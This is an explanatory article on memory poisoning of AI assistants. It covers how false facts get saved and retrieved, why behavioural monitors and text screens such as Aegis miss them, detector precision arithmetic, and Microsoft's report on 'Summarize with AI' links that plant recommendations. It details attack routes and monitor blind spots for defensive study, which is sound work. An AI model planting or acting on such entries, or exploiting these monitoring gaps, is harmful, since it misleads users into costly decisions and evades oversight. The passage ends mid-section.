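# Finding one false fact in an AI assistant's memory, and why watching its behaviour does not reveal it

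## How an assistant stores facts and what a monitor can see

A large language model keeps no record of a conversation after it ends. An AI assistant built on one can draw on earlier conversations, or sessions, only because its software saves some text and gives it to the model as input again later. This saved text is the assistant's persistent memory, and each saved item, such as the name of the user's travel agent, is a memory entry. ChatGPT and Claude both offer persistent memory, which means most users repeat themselves less.

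It also lets mistakes persist. An assistant can reuse a false entry in every later session where the entry looks relevant, so anyone who plants one can influence sessions they never take part in. Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content as an ordinary memory entry. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives it its own category, and OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) attributes the problem to agents that carry untrusted input into later reasoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites real cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

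### From a saved sentence to an action

Suppose a company's assistant holds 500 memory entries about one employee's work, and 499 of them are true. The other reads "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider", but the company has no such provider. This false entry comes from an illustrative scenario in *Beyond Prompt Injection* by Faizan, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint. In the scenario, an assistant picks up the claim from a web page and recommends the fake provider a month later, when the user reports a cancelled flight. The 499 true entries are an addition to the scenario to make the arithmetic possible.

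*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. The false provider passes through four of them: write, store, retrieve and act. The other two, sharing between agents and deletion, matter little for this example.

At the write step, part of a session becomes a saved sentence. Dash, Ge and colleagues found four ways this happens. The assistant may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow its developer's standing policy to save whatever seems useful, summarise a session that has ended or grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found 2,050 memory entries, spread over 65 of those users. Only 4% followed an explicit request; ChatGPT saved the other 96% without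 being asked. ChatGPT also has a background process, "dreaming", that picks useful information out of a user's chat history outside the conversation, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A monitor therefore can't treat an entry as suspicious because nobody asked for it, since that is true of nearly all entries.

In the sample record Faizan proposes, the stored entry includes the sentence, its source, the kind of source (a web page), the date, and a note that the user never confirmed it. Dash, Ge and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking an entry's provenance (where it came from).

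Retrieval picks the few entries most relevant to the current request and shows them to the model. The usual method converts the request and every entry into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then ranks the entries by how close they are to the request, regardless of whether they are true. In the tests reported in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), the system showed the model the top 15 entries. A message about a cancelled flight is close in meaning to a sentence about emergency bookings, so the false provider will probably be among them.

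Finally, the model reads the request alongside the retrieved entries and writes an answer or makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email. Here it tells the employee to contact ABC Travel Support. If it has access to email, it may send the provider the booking details itself.

### A false fact is not a hidden instruction

Most work on protecting assistants from hostile text concerns prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. For example, a page might tell the model to ignore its user and forward the inbox. False-fact poisoning is memory poisoning in which the entry states something untrue but contains no instruction.

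One incident can involve both an instruction and a false fact. The web page in Faizan's scenario contains an instruction, hidden from human readers, to remember the provider, and a filter that read the page might have caught it. But only a bare claim reaches the store, so a defender who audits the store a week later won't see the instruction. A false fact can also get in without an instruction. If the developer's policy is to save useful information, a plausible statement in a document can qualify by itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues call attacks of this kind "weak-signal" because the text contains no pattern for a classifier to find.

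A poisoned memory entry also lasts longer than a prompt injection, because it has to be written successfully only once, whereas an injection must be in the model's context each time it takes effect.

Some protections against prompt injection restrict what untrusted text may cause the assistant to do. Karunanidhi points out that such controls do not address a false belief, because no outside text has taken control of the assistant, which is supposed to use the names in its memory. A rule that forbade emails to unapproved addresses could still limit the damage, but it would not correct the bad advice. Screening the text is difficult because a true sentence and a false one can have the same form. To reject the entry about ABC Travel Support, a screen would need information about the real provider, and a system that already had that information would have little use for the memory. Karunanidhi's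 test of text screening supports this argument.

### Where a defender can look

A monitor can look for the false provider in five places. The earliest is the text of the entry as it is written to memory, where the monitor sees one sentence and possibly its source. This is the only point where a defender can stop the entry before any session uses it, but it is also where the monitor has the least to compare the entry against.

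The defender can get more context from the store itself by reading all 500 entries side by side. If another entry names the company's travel portal as the official provider, the two conflict, and Faizan proposes holding the newer one until the user confirms it. If no other entry mentions travel providers, the comparison finds no conflict. Some products make this kind of inspection harder. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the older version of ChatGPT's memory keeps an explicit list of items, whereas the newer one continually updates a broad summary. The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and it has no clear separate entries for a method that judges them one at a time.

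A defender can also examine the retrieved set, the 15 or so entries that the model saw for one request. This narrows the search a great deal if someone recorded the set. Whether a record exists depends on how the assistant reads its memory. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude asks to read or write a file and the developer's application carries out the request, so the developer can log every operation. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested two agents, both running GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw reads memory only through a search tool, while HERMES copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. Among poisoned entries that had made it into the store, an average of 17.4% influenced a later OpenClaw session, against 64.7% for HERMES. Dash, Ge and colleagues attribute the high HERMES figure to the automatic loading, which also leaves no separate retrieval step to log.

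Even where a retrieval step exists, the logs may not include the text it retrieved. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that holds a model's full inputs and outputs opt-in. A company that never turned it on may have a record that the assistant called the model on a given day, but no record of the memory text the model read.

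Behavioural monitoring means watching an assistant's outputs, tool calls and logs for departures from normal, and it usually relies on tool calls. In the travel case, the assistant checks its memory and perhaps sends an email, as it would if the entry were true. The recipient's new address is a real clue, but an employee's first email to any genuine supplier also goes to a new address.

The last place to look is the answer, which names a provider politely and relevantly. A reader who doesn't know the company's actual arrangements will find nothing wrong with it. The "Sources" list that ChatGPT sometimes shows under a reply can reveal that a saved memory contributed, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) covers memories that mislead for reasons such as a changed environment or conflicting knowledge, and reports cases in which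 the agent's answers gave no sign of the false memory. It did find a signal in the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Its method ranked false memories above sound ones 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the setting, where guessing would give 50%. But the method requires access to those numbers, which companies that use a model through a vendor's service don't normally have.

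In all five places, the difficulty is that the assistant is working correctly from a false premise. It saved a statement that looked useful, retrieved it when the subject came up, and gave advice that would have been good if the statement were true. Behavioural monitoring is designed to detect malfunctions, so it misses the false entry. Exposing the entry requires information from outside these steps: a list of approved suppliers, a second entry that contradicts it, a record of where the statement came from, or the user's own knowledge.

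### The write and the use fall in different sessions

The month between the web page and the cancelled flight also makes the attack harder to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm, and places memory poisoning among those where the two happen in different sessions. The planting looks like a normal memory write, the harm begins with a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Lin and colleagues make the same point about detectors that examine one exchange at a time, noting that the poisoning is over before the poisoned memory is used.

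In the example, the first session's log shows the assistant reading a travel advisory and saving one sentence. The log from a month later contains a question about a flight, a memory read and a recommendation. An analyst with only the later log can't trace the recommendation to an anonymous web page, and the earlier log alone shows no harm to investigate. The earlier log may also be gone by then, since a user can delete a ChatGPT chat without necessarily deleting the memory saved from it.

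Chu's remedy is to audit memory across sessions, which requires an identifier that connects each entry to the session that wrote it and to every session that read it. This makes it possible to trace an entry once somebody suspects a problem, but it doesn't give them a reason to suspect one. Together, the two logs show that the assistant read something, saved it and used it later, which is also the history of many of the true entries.

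### Counting the false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of bad items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad, and it matters most to whoever has to check the flags. Recall and the false positive rate belong to the detector and the kind of text it reads. Precision depends also on how rare the bad items are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the relation, in which $p$ is the share of bad items:

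$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{recall}}{p \times \text{recall} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

For the travel assistant, $p$ is 1 in 500. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1.5% would flag, on average, 0.9 false entries and 499 × 0.015, or about 7.5, true ones. Its precision would be 0.9 divided by 8.4, or roughly 11%. The false positive rate comes from Karunanidhi's text screen, which flagged 1.5% of harmless sentences full of words that tend to set off injection detectors. The assumed recall is generous, because the same screen reached 0.83 on injected instructions, and plain false facts are harder to detect.

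A lower false positive rate improves matters, but slowly:

| False positive rate | True entries flagged, of 499 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 11% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 27% |
| 0.18% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 90% |

For half of its flags to be right, the detector can flag no more than about one true entry in 550. At the 1.5% rate, the same detector would have a precision of 98% in a test with equal numbers of true and false entries. Published tests are often closer to that even mix than to a memory where false entries are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' activity logs. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. They then recalculated precision for a detector of their own with attacks in 2% of sessions, a more realistic rate.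 The detector, trained on synthetic sessions generated with Llama 3.3 70B, scored a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time, but its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. These figures are for whole sessions rather than memory entries, but the same arithmetic applies.

An employee could read the eight flagged entries out of 500 in a few minutes and would probably recognise that the company has never heard of ABC Travel Support. For a one-off check of a store already under suspicion, 11% precision is quite useful, although a recall of 0.9 leaves a one-in-ten chance that the false entry isn't flagged.

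That calculation assumes the store contains a false entry, but a company that checks every employee's assistant doesn't know which stores do. If one store in a hundred has a single false entry, the detector checks 50,000 entries, flags about 750 true ones and has a 90% chance of catching the false one. Its precision falls to around 0.1%. Smaller stores produce fewer false flags, and real ones can be much smaller. The ChatGPT users with saved memories in the study by Dash, Wu and colleagues had about 32 entries each, but a hundred stores of that size would still produce about 48 false flags. Some entries may also be false without any attacker involved. In that study, 16% of entries did not rest directly on what the user had said. Some of those may be sound inferences, and others may be wrong guesses by ChatGPT, which a detector would be right to flag.

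## Planted recommendations in real assistants: Microsoft's 2026 report

Faizan invented the travel provider to illustrate a threat. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that real companies were trying to plant recommendations in people's assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

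### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to change an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in 14 industries including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. According to Microsoft, all of them were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Free website plugins make the buttons easy to add, which Microsoft thinks explains how fast they spread.

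Many of the prompts asked the assistant to treat a site as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of marketing copy into memory, including product features and selling points. These come closest to false-fact poisoning because they leave a product description in memory. Planted recommendations can also be harder to check than the entry about ABC Travel Support. An employer could check its records and find that it has no such booking provider, but no record can disprove the claim that a financial blog is the best source on cryptocurrency.

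All of these figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an entry or how many recommendations changed. It did demonstrate the mechanism with a fictional website, which appeared among the assistant's stored memories as a trusted source after a click on the summary button. It also said success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

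There is a little evidence from the website owners' side that people use such buttons. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, the search consultant Casey Markee gives figures for Leite's Culinaria, a food blog that added AI buttons in June 2025. Its readers clicked to find ingredient substitutes 5,416 times and to summarise a recipe 745 times. Markee doesn't report how many of the clicks left anything in an assistant's memory.

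Planted text doesn't always help the company that planted it. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes a test with a retrieved document rather than a memory entry. The experimenter put a prompt injection promoting one brand into one of 40 documents about wireless earbuds, then ran more than 4,500 trials on four GPT models and three Claude models. The GPT models recommended the brand 23 percentage points more often than without the injection. Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often, and Claude Opus 46 points less. A defender who sees only the planted text therefore can't tell whether it will make the assistant recommend the brand more often, less often, or no differently.

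The evidence on whether people would notice a slanted answer supports Microsoft's concern. The Media Online's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that slipped in undisclosed advertising, and one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. The advertising influenced people's product choices, and most participants didn't recognise the manipulation. The experimenters built the advertising into the chatbot, so the result doesn't show how often a poisoned memory produces a slanted answer.

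### The executive's session

In Microsoft's hypothetical example of the harm, a chief financial officer (CFO) clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, gets a summary and forgets about it. The assistant has also saved the sentence "Relecloud is the best cloud infrastructure provider to recommend for enterprise investments." Relecloud is a fictional company. Weeks later the CFO asks the assistant to research cloud vendors for a major investment. The assistant returns a detailed analysis that strongly recommends Relecloud, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract.

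Microsoft doesn't describe the log of that later session. If the assistant can search the web and read its memory, a monitor would record roughly the following.

| What the monitor records | The CFO's session | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A question about cloud vendors | Comparing vendors is part of a CFO's job, and the CFO typed the question |
| The memory read | A search for entries about cloud services | The assistant does this whenever a stored entry might be relevant |
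| The retrieved text, if the company logs it | One sentence that names Relecloud as the best provider | The CFO could have stated this preference |
| Tool calls | Web searches and visits to vendors' sites, including Relecloud's | The task requires research |
| The answer | A detailed comparison with Relecloud in first place | The CFO wanted a recommendation, and some vendor has to come first |

The contract doesn't appear in the log, because people negotiate and sign it outside the assistant. Security teams also won't find the evidence they usually look for, because a poisoned memory involves no malware or stolen credentials (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 2026). Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that untrusted data mixed with trusted data "blends in as normal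 reasoning".

The retrieved text is the only evidence in the log that this opinion was planted and not the CFO's own. Comparing many employees' sessions might help a little, since an analyst could notice if several assistants began to recommend Relecloud in the same month. But each click changes only one person's memory, and the same pattern would appear if Relecloud had improved.

### Finding the link instead of the effect

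Microsoft's researchers came across the practice while looking into prompt injection, not by noticing strange advice, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Most of the evidence they collected was links. When a link opens an assistant with a request already filled in, the request is part of the web address, so anyone who has the address can read it. The researchers drew on addresses in email traffic, patterns on the public web and signals from Defender, Microsoft's security software.

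Microsoft also published sample searches that administrators can run on their own records. Each one looks for addresses that lead to an AI assistant, extracts the pre-filled request, and checks it for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". One search covers email, another covers messages in Microsoft Teams, and a third lists the users who clicked such a link.

This works because the instruction is still in the link. An administrator can find the link before anyone clicks it, without relying on what any assistant later says. But a link shows only that someone tried to plant a recommendation. Even a recorded click doesn't show whether the assistant saved the recommendation.

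The searches also look only for links with a pre-filled request. Microsoft names two other routes into memory: instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages, and prompts that someone persuades the user to paste in. The page in Faizan's scenario used hidden text, so these searches would not have found it.

Microsoft gives no recall or false positive rate for the searches. The word list includes "future" and "memory", so a colleague's link to a question about the future of solar power, or about computer memory, would set off a false alarm. Recall is harder to judge. Microsoft observed that every prompt it found contained a phrase meant to make the instruction last, such as "remember". But if the researchers searched with words like those in the published list, they would have missed any prompt without them.

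An administrator who starts looking only after a bad recommendation may also find that the click is too old to appear in the search. The sample searches cover one week, and administrators can extend them to 30 days. The CFO clicked the button "weeks earlier". Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* retells the story with added details and puts the click six weeks before the recommendation, which is too early for a 30-day search. An administrator who runs the search every week would see the click within days.

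### Checks for users and administrators

Microsoft advises users to hover over a button to see where it leads before clicking, and to treat AI links from untrusted sources as carefully as programs they might download. It also advises them to check other people's prompts for phrases such as "always" or "from now on" before pasting them in.

Microsoft tells users to review the entries already in their assistant's memory, through its settings, and delete any they don't remember creating. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under "Saved memories" in the personalisation settings. Microsoft also suggests that users who have clicked questionable links consider clearing the whole memory, which removes a planted entry without anyone having to identify it but also removes all the true ones. Someone who receives a suspicious recommendation can also ask the assistant to explain it and give references.

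Reading the stored entries is the check most likely to catch the planted sentence about Relecloud. Not remembering an entry is a poor reason to delete it, since ChatGPT saves most entries without being asked, but the CFO can recognise that they never held that opinion. Asking the assistant to explain its recommendation is less reliable, because the CFO would already have to be suspicious, and a detailed analysis from a trusted assistant gives them little reason to be. The assistant could also justify its choice by citing Relecloud's real merits, without mentioning the stored sentence.

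Administrators can apply the same search to other records that contain web addresses, such as web proxy logs and browser history. The searches and the memory settings work better together, because the company can use the list of people who clicked to decide whose memories to check first. Those people are much more likely than the average employee to have a planted entry, and they are also the best judges of which entries are theirs.

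### How ATLAS and OWASP classify it

Microsoft files the practice under "AI Agent Context Poisoning" in ATLAS, the US nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry dates from September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and has subdivisions for memory and for the message history of a single conversation. Microsoft also maps the practice to two other entries, one for the user's click on a malicious link and one for the prompt injection in the link's address.

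MITRE's *Memory* defines the memory subdivision as manipulating a model's memory so that changes persist into future chat sessions. It describes attackers planting memories through prompt injection, and these memories may either give instructions or promote a hidden agenda. The Relecloud sentence fits this description well, but a false statement that an assistant picks up from an ordinary document, with no injected instruction, fits it less well.

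OWASP's wording is broader. Its category ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", is part of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025. A draft of the category quotes an earlier OWASP guide, which defines memory poisoning as introducing "malicious or false data" into an AI's memory systems, so a plain false fact qualifies.

### How common it is

Microsoft concluded that the scale and variety of its cases "suggest this technique is already widespread". Nine months later, O'Flaherty reported the opposite view from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, who said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that mainly researchers demonstrate it.

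Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on assistants' memory. Habler's team at Cisco found MemoryTrap, a now-fixed way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites an academic attack called MINJA, tested on the older models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. MINJA got its records into memory in more than 95% of attempts and achieved the attacker's aim in more than 70%. TechRadar adds that later researchers considered the test conditions idealised.

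Microsoft and Kasabji are mostly counting different things. Microsoft counts a company as using the technique once it publishes a link that tries to plant a recommendation, even if no assistant's memory changes. Kasabji's claim is about attackers, and Microsoft itself describes the companies it found as "legitimate businesses, not threat actors". Thirty-one marketing campaigns could therefore exist without criminals or spies using the technique widely.

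The same distinction affects the ATLAS entry. MITRE rates each technique by the evidence behind it: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In April 2026, two months after Microsoft's report, a third-party copy of the entry (insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*) still had the label "demonstrated". If "threat actor" excludes businesses promoting themselves, that label was consistent with Microsoft's evidence. The label may have changed since, because the catalogue has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

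An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), treats the attempts alone as realised harm. It also gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts. The OECD says such entries don't represent its official views. Markee, however, argues that many buttons aren't attacks. If the reader can see the pre-filled request and chooses to run it, Markee considers that closer to bookmarking a site, and objects only to instructions hidden from the reader. Visible and hidden requests could leave identically worded memory entries, so a defender reading the store couldn't tell which kind had produced an entry.

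Microsoft has good evidence that companies are trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memory, but Kasabji may be right that few attackers are. Neither reports what share of real memory entries were planted, and a defender needs that figure to estimate precision. Microsoft's 50 prompts could have produced thousands of planted entries or almost none.

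## Plainly worded false facts and text screening: the Aegis test

Microsoft's searches find a planting attempt because the link contains an instruction to remember something. A false fact in ordinary words has no such instruction for a search to match. In August 2026, Karunanidhi measured how much damage such entries do and whether a text screen stops them. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system that screens each entry before saving it and is made by Karunanidhi's employer, Quantify Labs.

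### 360 false entries

The experiment used LongMemEval, a public benchmark for assistants' long-term memory. Each of its 500 questions has its own history of about 50 chat sessions, which contains the information needed for the answer. Karunanidhi loaded each history into Aegis as about 250 entries, one per exchange between user and assistant, and kept the histories separate. Aegis retrieved the 15 entries closest to each question. Claude Sonnet 5 then had to answer from those entries alone or say that it didn't know, and GPT-4o, an older model, graded the answers.

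With no false entries in the store, this arrangement got 86% of the 500 questions right. Karunanidhi then picked 120 of the questions at random and added three false entries for each, written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The three entries for a question all give the same wrong answer, in wording close to the question's, and are written as short pieces of normal conversation. In one, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have, and the assistant answers 15, when the user has 20. The 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the store, and none contains an instruction.

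Accuracy on the 120 questions fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36. Retrieval caused most of the drop. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries took up 20% of the retrieved text on average, or three of the 15 places. Some of the new wrong answers differed from the planted ones, because false entries can disrupt a model's answer without making it repeat the false fact.

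Retrieving more entries to dilute the false ones might not help. When Karunanidhi raised the number of retrieved entries from 15 to 50, with no false entries present, accuracy on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 74% to 61% because the model counted plausible but irrelevant items.

Aegis screened all 360 false entries as they arrived and refused none of them. When the full benchmark was loaded, it refused 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they contained text that looked like passwords.

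### What the four stages look for

Aegis passes each new entry through up to four checks. Karunanidhi tested them on 250 indirect prompt injections, which reach an assistant through content it reads. The recall column shows the cumulative share of injections caught after each check.

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall on indirect injections | What it finds in the playlist entry |
|---|---|---|---|
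| 1. Input validation | Excessive length, malformed data, odd character encoding | 0 | A short, well-formed text |
| 2. Secrets detector | Passwords, API keys, card numbers, personal data | 0.620 | No secrets |
| 3. Injection rules | Phrases that override instructions, change the model's role or send data out | 0.620 | No such phrases |
| 4. Language-model classifier | Anything that Claude Haiku 4.5 judges to be an attack | 0.832 | An ordinary conversation |

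Stage 4 runs on only some entries, including all those from untrusted sources, and Karunanidhi labelled all the false entries untrusted. The classifier refuses an entry when its confidence is at least 0.8, and at lower confidence it can flag an entry without refusing it. The 0.832 is based on flags and the zero on refusals, so they aren't quite the same measure. Karunanidhi also describes the false entries as passing unflagged.

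The recall of 0.832 also depends heavily on strings in the injected text that looked like credentials, which have little to do with deception. The secrets detector alone accounts for 155 of the roughly 208 injections that the full pipeline caught. The rules written specifically for injections added nothing on this test set, although they caught 14% of a separate set of direct injections.

On 339 harmless sentences with suspicious wording, the first three stages flagged 1.5% and all four flagged 3.5%. The paper's abstract puts the 1.5% beside the recall of 0.832, but the two figures come from different configurations. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, a detector with a recall of 0.9 would flag about 17 true entries in the 500-entry travel store, and its precision would be 5%, compared with 11% at a rate of 1.5%. The full pipeline flagged none of 750 typical memory entries.

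Aegis is a good screen by the standards of injection detectors. Two widely used detectors built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model, caught about 66% of the indirect injections and flagged 43% of the harmless sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked directly for a verdict, did better than the full Aegis pipeline, with a recall of 0.932 at the same 3.5% false-positive rate. But Karunanidhi ran only Aegis on the 360 false entries, so the result of zero detections may not hold for the others.

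The measurement is fairly precise. A screen with a true recall of 0.8% would refuse none of 360 independent entries about one time in twenty, so 0.8% is an approximate upper bound on the recall. The entries come in threes that make the same claim, and counting each trio once raises the bound to 2.5%. Both bounds are far below 83.2%.

### Fifteen playlists or twenty

Karunanidhi argues that no screen could have done much better from the text alone, because an entry's text alone doesn't determine whether it is false. If the user deletes five playlists next month, the entry that gives the number as 15 becomes true and any entry that gives it as 20 becomes false, though the wording of both is unchanged. A screen that reads only the text must classify each entry the same way before and after the deletion.

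If false entries look like true ones as a group, a screen flags the same share of both, so its recall equals its false positive rate. Its precision then equals the share of all entries that are false, which is one in 500 in the travel store. The defender would do as well by picking entries at random.

Whether text screening can find false entries depends on whether they differ as a group from true ones. They may, because an attacker's goal can show in the text. Dash, Ge and colleagues ran four injection detectors on texts designed to poison an assistant's memory. Some of these texts contained no instruction, including fabricated policies, invented records of past successes and harmful procedures. The best detector, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, caught 84% of the texts with instructions and 42.5% of those without, and flagged 1% of harmless texts. A smaller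 detector, PIGuard, caught 18% of the texts without instructions. Retraining it on memory poisoning raised that to 47%, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

So a detector can catch some fabricated facts. One example in that study is a document stating that staff normally re-enter their credentials at an outside web address to keep their Wi-Fi connection. The document contains no instruction, but a request for credentials at an unfamiliar address is suspicious whether or not the policy exists. A memory that gives the wrong number of playlists contains no such request.

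*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar partial success. It tests ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,227 cases in which planted entries can lead an assistant to a wrong answer or action. In the cases with a single planted entry, the assistants gave the planted answer 45% of the time without any defence. PromptGuard, an injection detector, reduced that to 13%, and a Qwen3-8B judge that also saw a summary of the existing memory reduced it to 12%.

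These numbers don't contradict Karunanidhi's zero. Gao and colleagues define their single-entry cases as ones where the harm is visible when the assistant saves the entry. Their example is a plain false statement that a company's software service has moved to a new web address, but it includes the address, which nobody has seen before. Only 277 of the 1,227 cases concern facts, and more than half concern preferences. Gao and colleagues don't report each defence's effect on the false facts alone.

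### Which false facts an outside check could catch

A screen that can consult something besides the text is in a better position, provided that the answer exists somewhere.

| Stored claim | Where the true answer is | What can go wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| A company's phone number | The company's own website or an internal directory | The directory may be out of date |
| The user has 15 playlists | The Spotify account, if the assistant can read it | The count changes, so a mismatch may mean only that the entry is old |
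| ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider | The employer's list of approved suppliers | A small employer may have no such list |
| The user prefers aisle seats | Only the user knows | The user has to answer a question about it |

The phone number is the easiest to check. An assistant with access to the account could also quickly check the playlist count, even though it seems private. The seat preference is hard to check, and so is the planted sentence calling Relecloud the best cloud provider, once the assistant has recorded it as the CFO's opinion. Earlier conversations might support or contradict a preference, but people change their minds, so a conflict wouldn't settle which version is right.

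The objection that a system with the answer wouldn't need the memory is fair for the playlists, since an assistant connected to Spotify should look them up there. It is weaker for the phone number, because looking up a number once, when the assistant saves it, takes less work than looking it up in every later session. A defender could also reserve the lookups for entries that would do real harm if false, such as payment details.

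When the assistant saves an entry, the source it came from is nearly always available to check it against. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a check that asks a language model several times whether the source supports the proposed entry, and saves the entry only if the average score is high enough. This can catch the assistant's own mistakes, such as recording 15 when the user said 20. It wouldn't catch the false entry about the travel provider, because that entry accurately reports a web page that names ABC Travel Support as the official provider.

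### Limits of the Aegis test

Karunanidhi's figures don't measure the effect of a single false entry, because each question had three that agreed with one another. A model may favour an answer that appears three times over a true one that appears once. A single false entry would take only one place in 15. It might still rank first, since its wording would be just as close to the question, but accuracy could fall much less than it did with three, from 0.850 to 0.300. The screening result isn't affected, because Aegis examined the entries one by one.

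The test also assumes that the attacker knows what the user will ask. The false entries were much closer in meaning to the questions than the genuine evidence was, by 0.32 on the similarity scale Aegis uses for ranking, where identical meanings score 1. Karunanidhi considers this assumption realistic for an assistant with a known purpose. It is realistic for a travel assistant, because anyone can guess that it will be asked about cancelled flights. It is less realistic for the playlists, where the attacker would have to anticipate a question about one person's Spotify account and would gain nothing from a wrong answer.

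Nobody adjusted the false entries after seeing how they performed, so a determined attacker could do more damage than this test showed. Karunanidhi planned a test with an attacker who adapts to the screen, but didn't finish it in time for the paper.

Karunanidhi was testing his own product. The main result reflects badly on Aegis, which makes it more believable. The same is true of a second result, that the product's default method of ranking entries by source made no measurable difference. But his conclusion that all text screening fails in this way is more favourable to Aegis than the alternative, that a different screen would have caught some of the entries. He concedes that this generalisation rests on the argument about text and not on measurements of other systems. The attack entries and test code are public, so running the other detectors on the 360 entries would be an easy way to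 check.

### Scoring entries for being unusual

Other detectors score how unusual an entry is, rather than looking for signs of attack, and reject the outliers in the hope of catching planted entries.

Gao and colleagues tested a simple version that compares a new entry with the trusted entries already in the store. Its score is

$$r = 0.55\,n + 0.25\,q + 0.20\,e$$

where $n$ is the share of the entry's words that don't appear in trusted memory, $q$ measures how new its web domains, email addresses and similar items are, and $e$ indicates suspicious external markers. The filter rejects an entry when $r$ is above 0.68.

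If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, this filter can't reject the playlist entry. The entry contains no address and no external marker, so it would score only 0.55 even if every word were new. The entry about the relocated software service contains a new web address, which can add 0.25. The filter then rejects it if at least 79% of its words are new, or at least 42% if the address also counts as a suspicious marker. In the single-entry cases, the filter reduced planted answers only from 45% to 41%.

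Unusual wording is an even worse guide. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, and it can expose attacks that rely on strange strings of characters. When Gao and colleagues rejected entries on perplexity alone, accuracy on tasks with no planted entry fell from 94% to 61%, and planted answers in the single-entry cases rose from 45% to 50%. Their explanation is that useful entries about server names and settings have high perplexity, while planted entries often read fluently. A version that also measured how far the entry departed from existing memory reduced planted answers to 21%.

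Gao and colleagues aimed to set the thresholds so that a filter keeps 85% of clean entries. In a store of 500, such a filter would flag about 75 true entries. Their figures for clean tasks don't fully reflect these false alarms, because the novelty filter let the background entries for those tasks through without scoring them.

Memory software such as Mem0 and LangMem can also remove odd wording before a defender sees it, because it rewrites conversations into short facts. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that this rewriting turns casual, hedged remarks into confident statements, which assistants then obey. If a user says they think they have about 15 playlists, the software may store only that they have 15, removing the one clue in the text that the number might be wrong.

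### MEMSAD: entries that sit too close to the questions

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) instead treats a memory entry as suspicious if it is too close in meaning to the user's questions. A planted entry has to be close to those questions to come up when the user asks about its subject.

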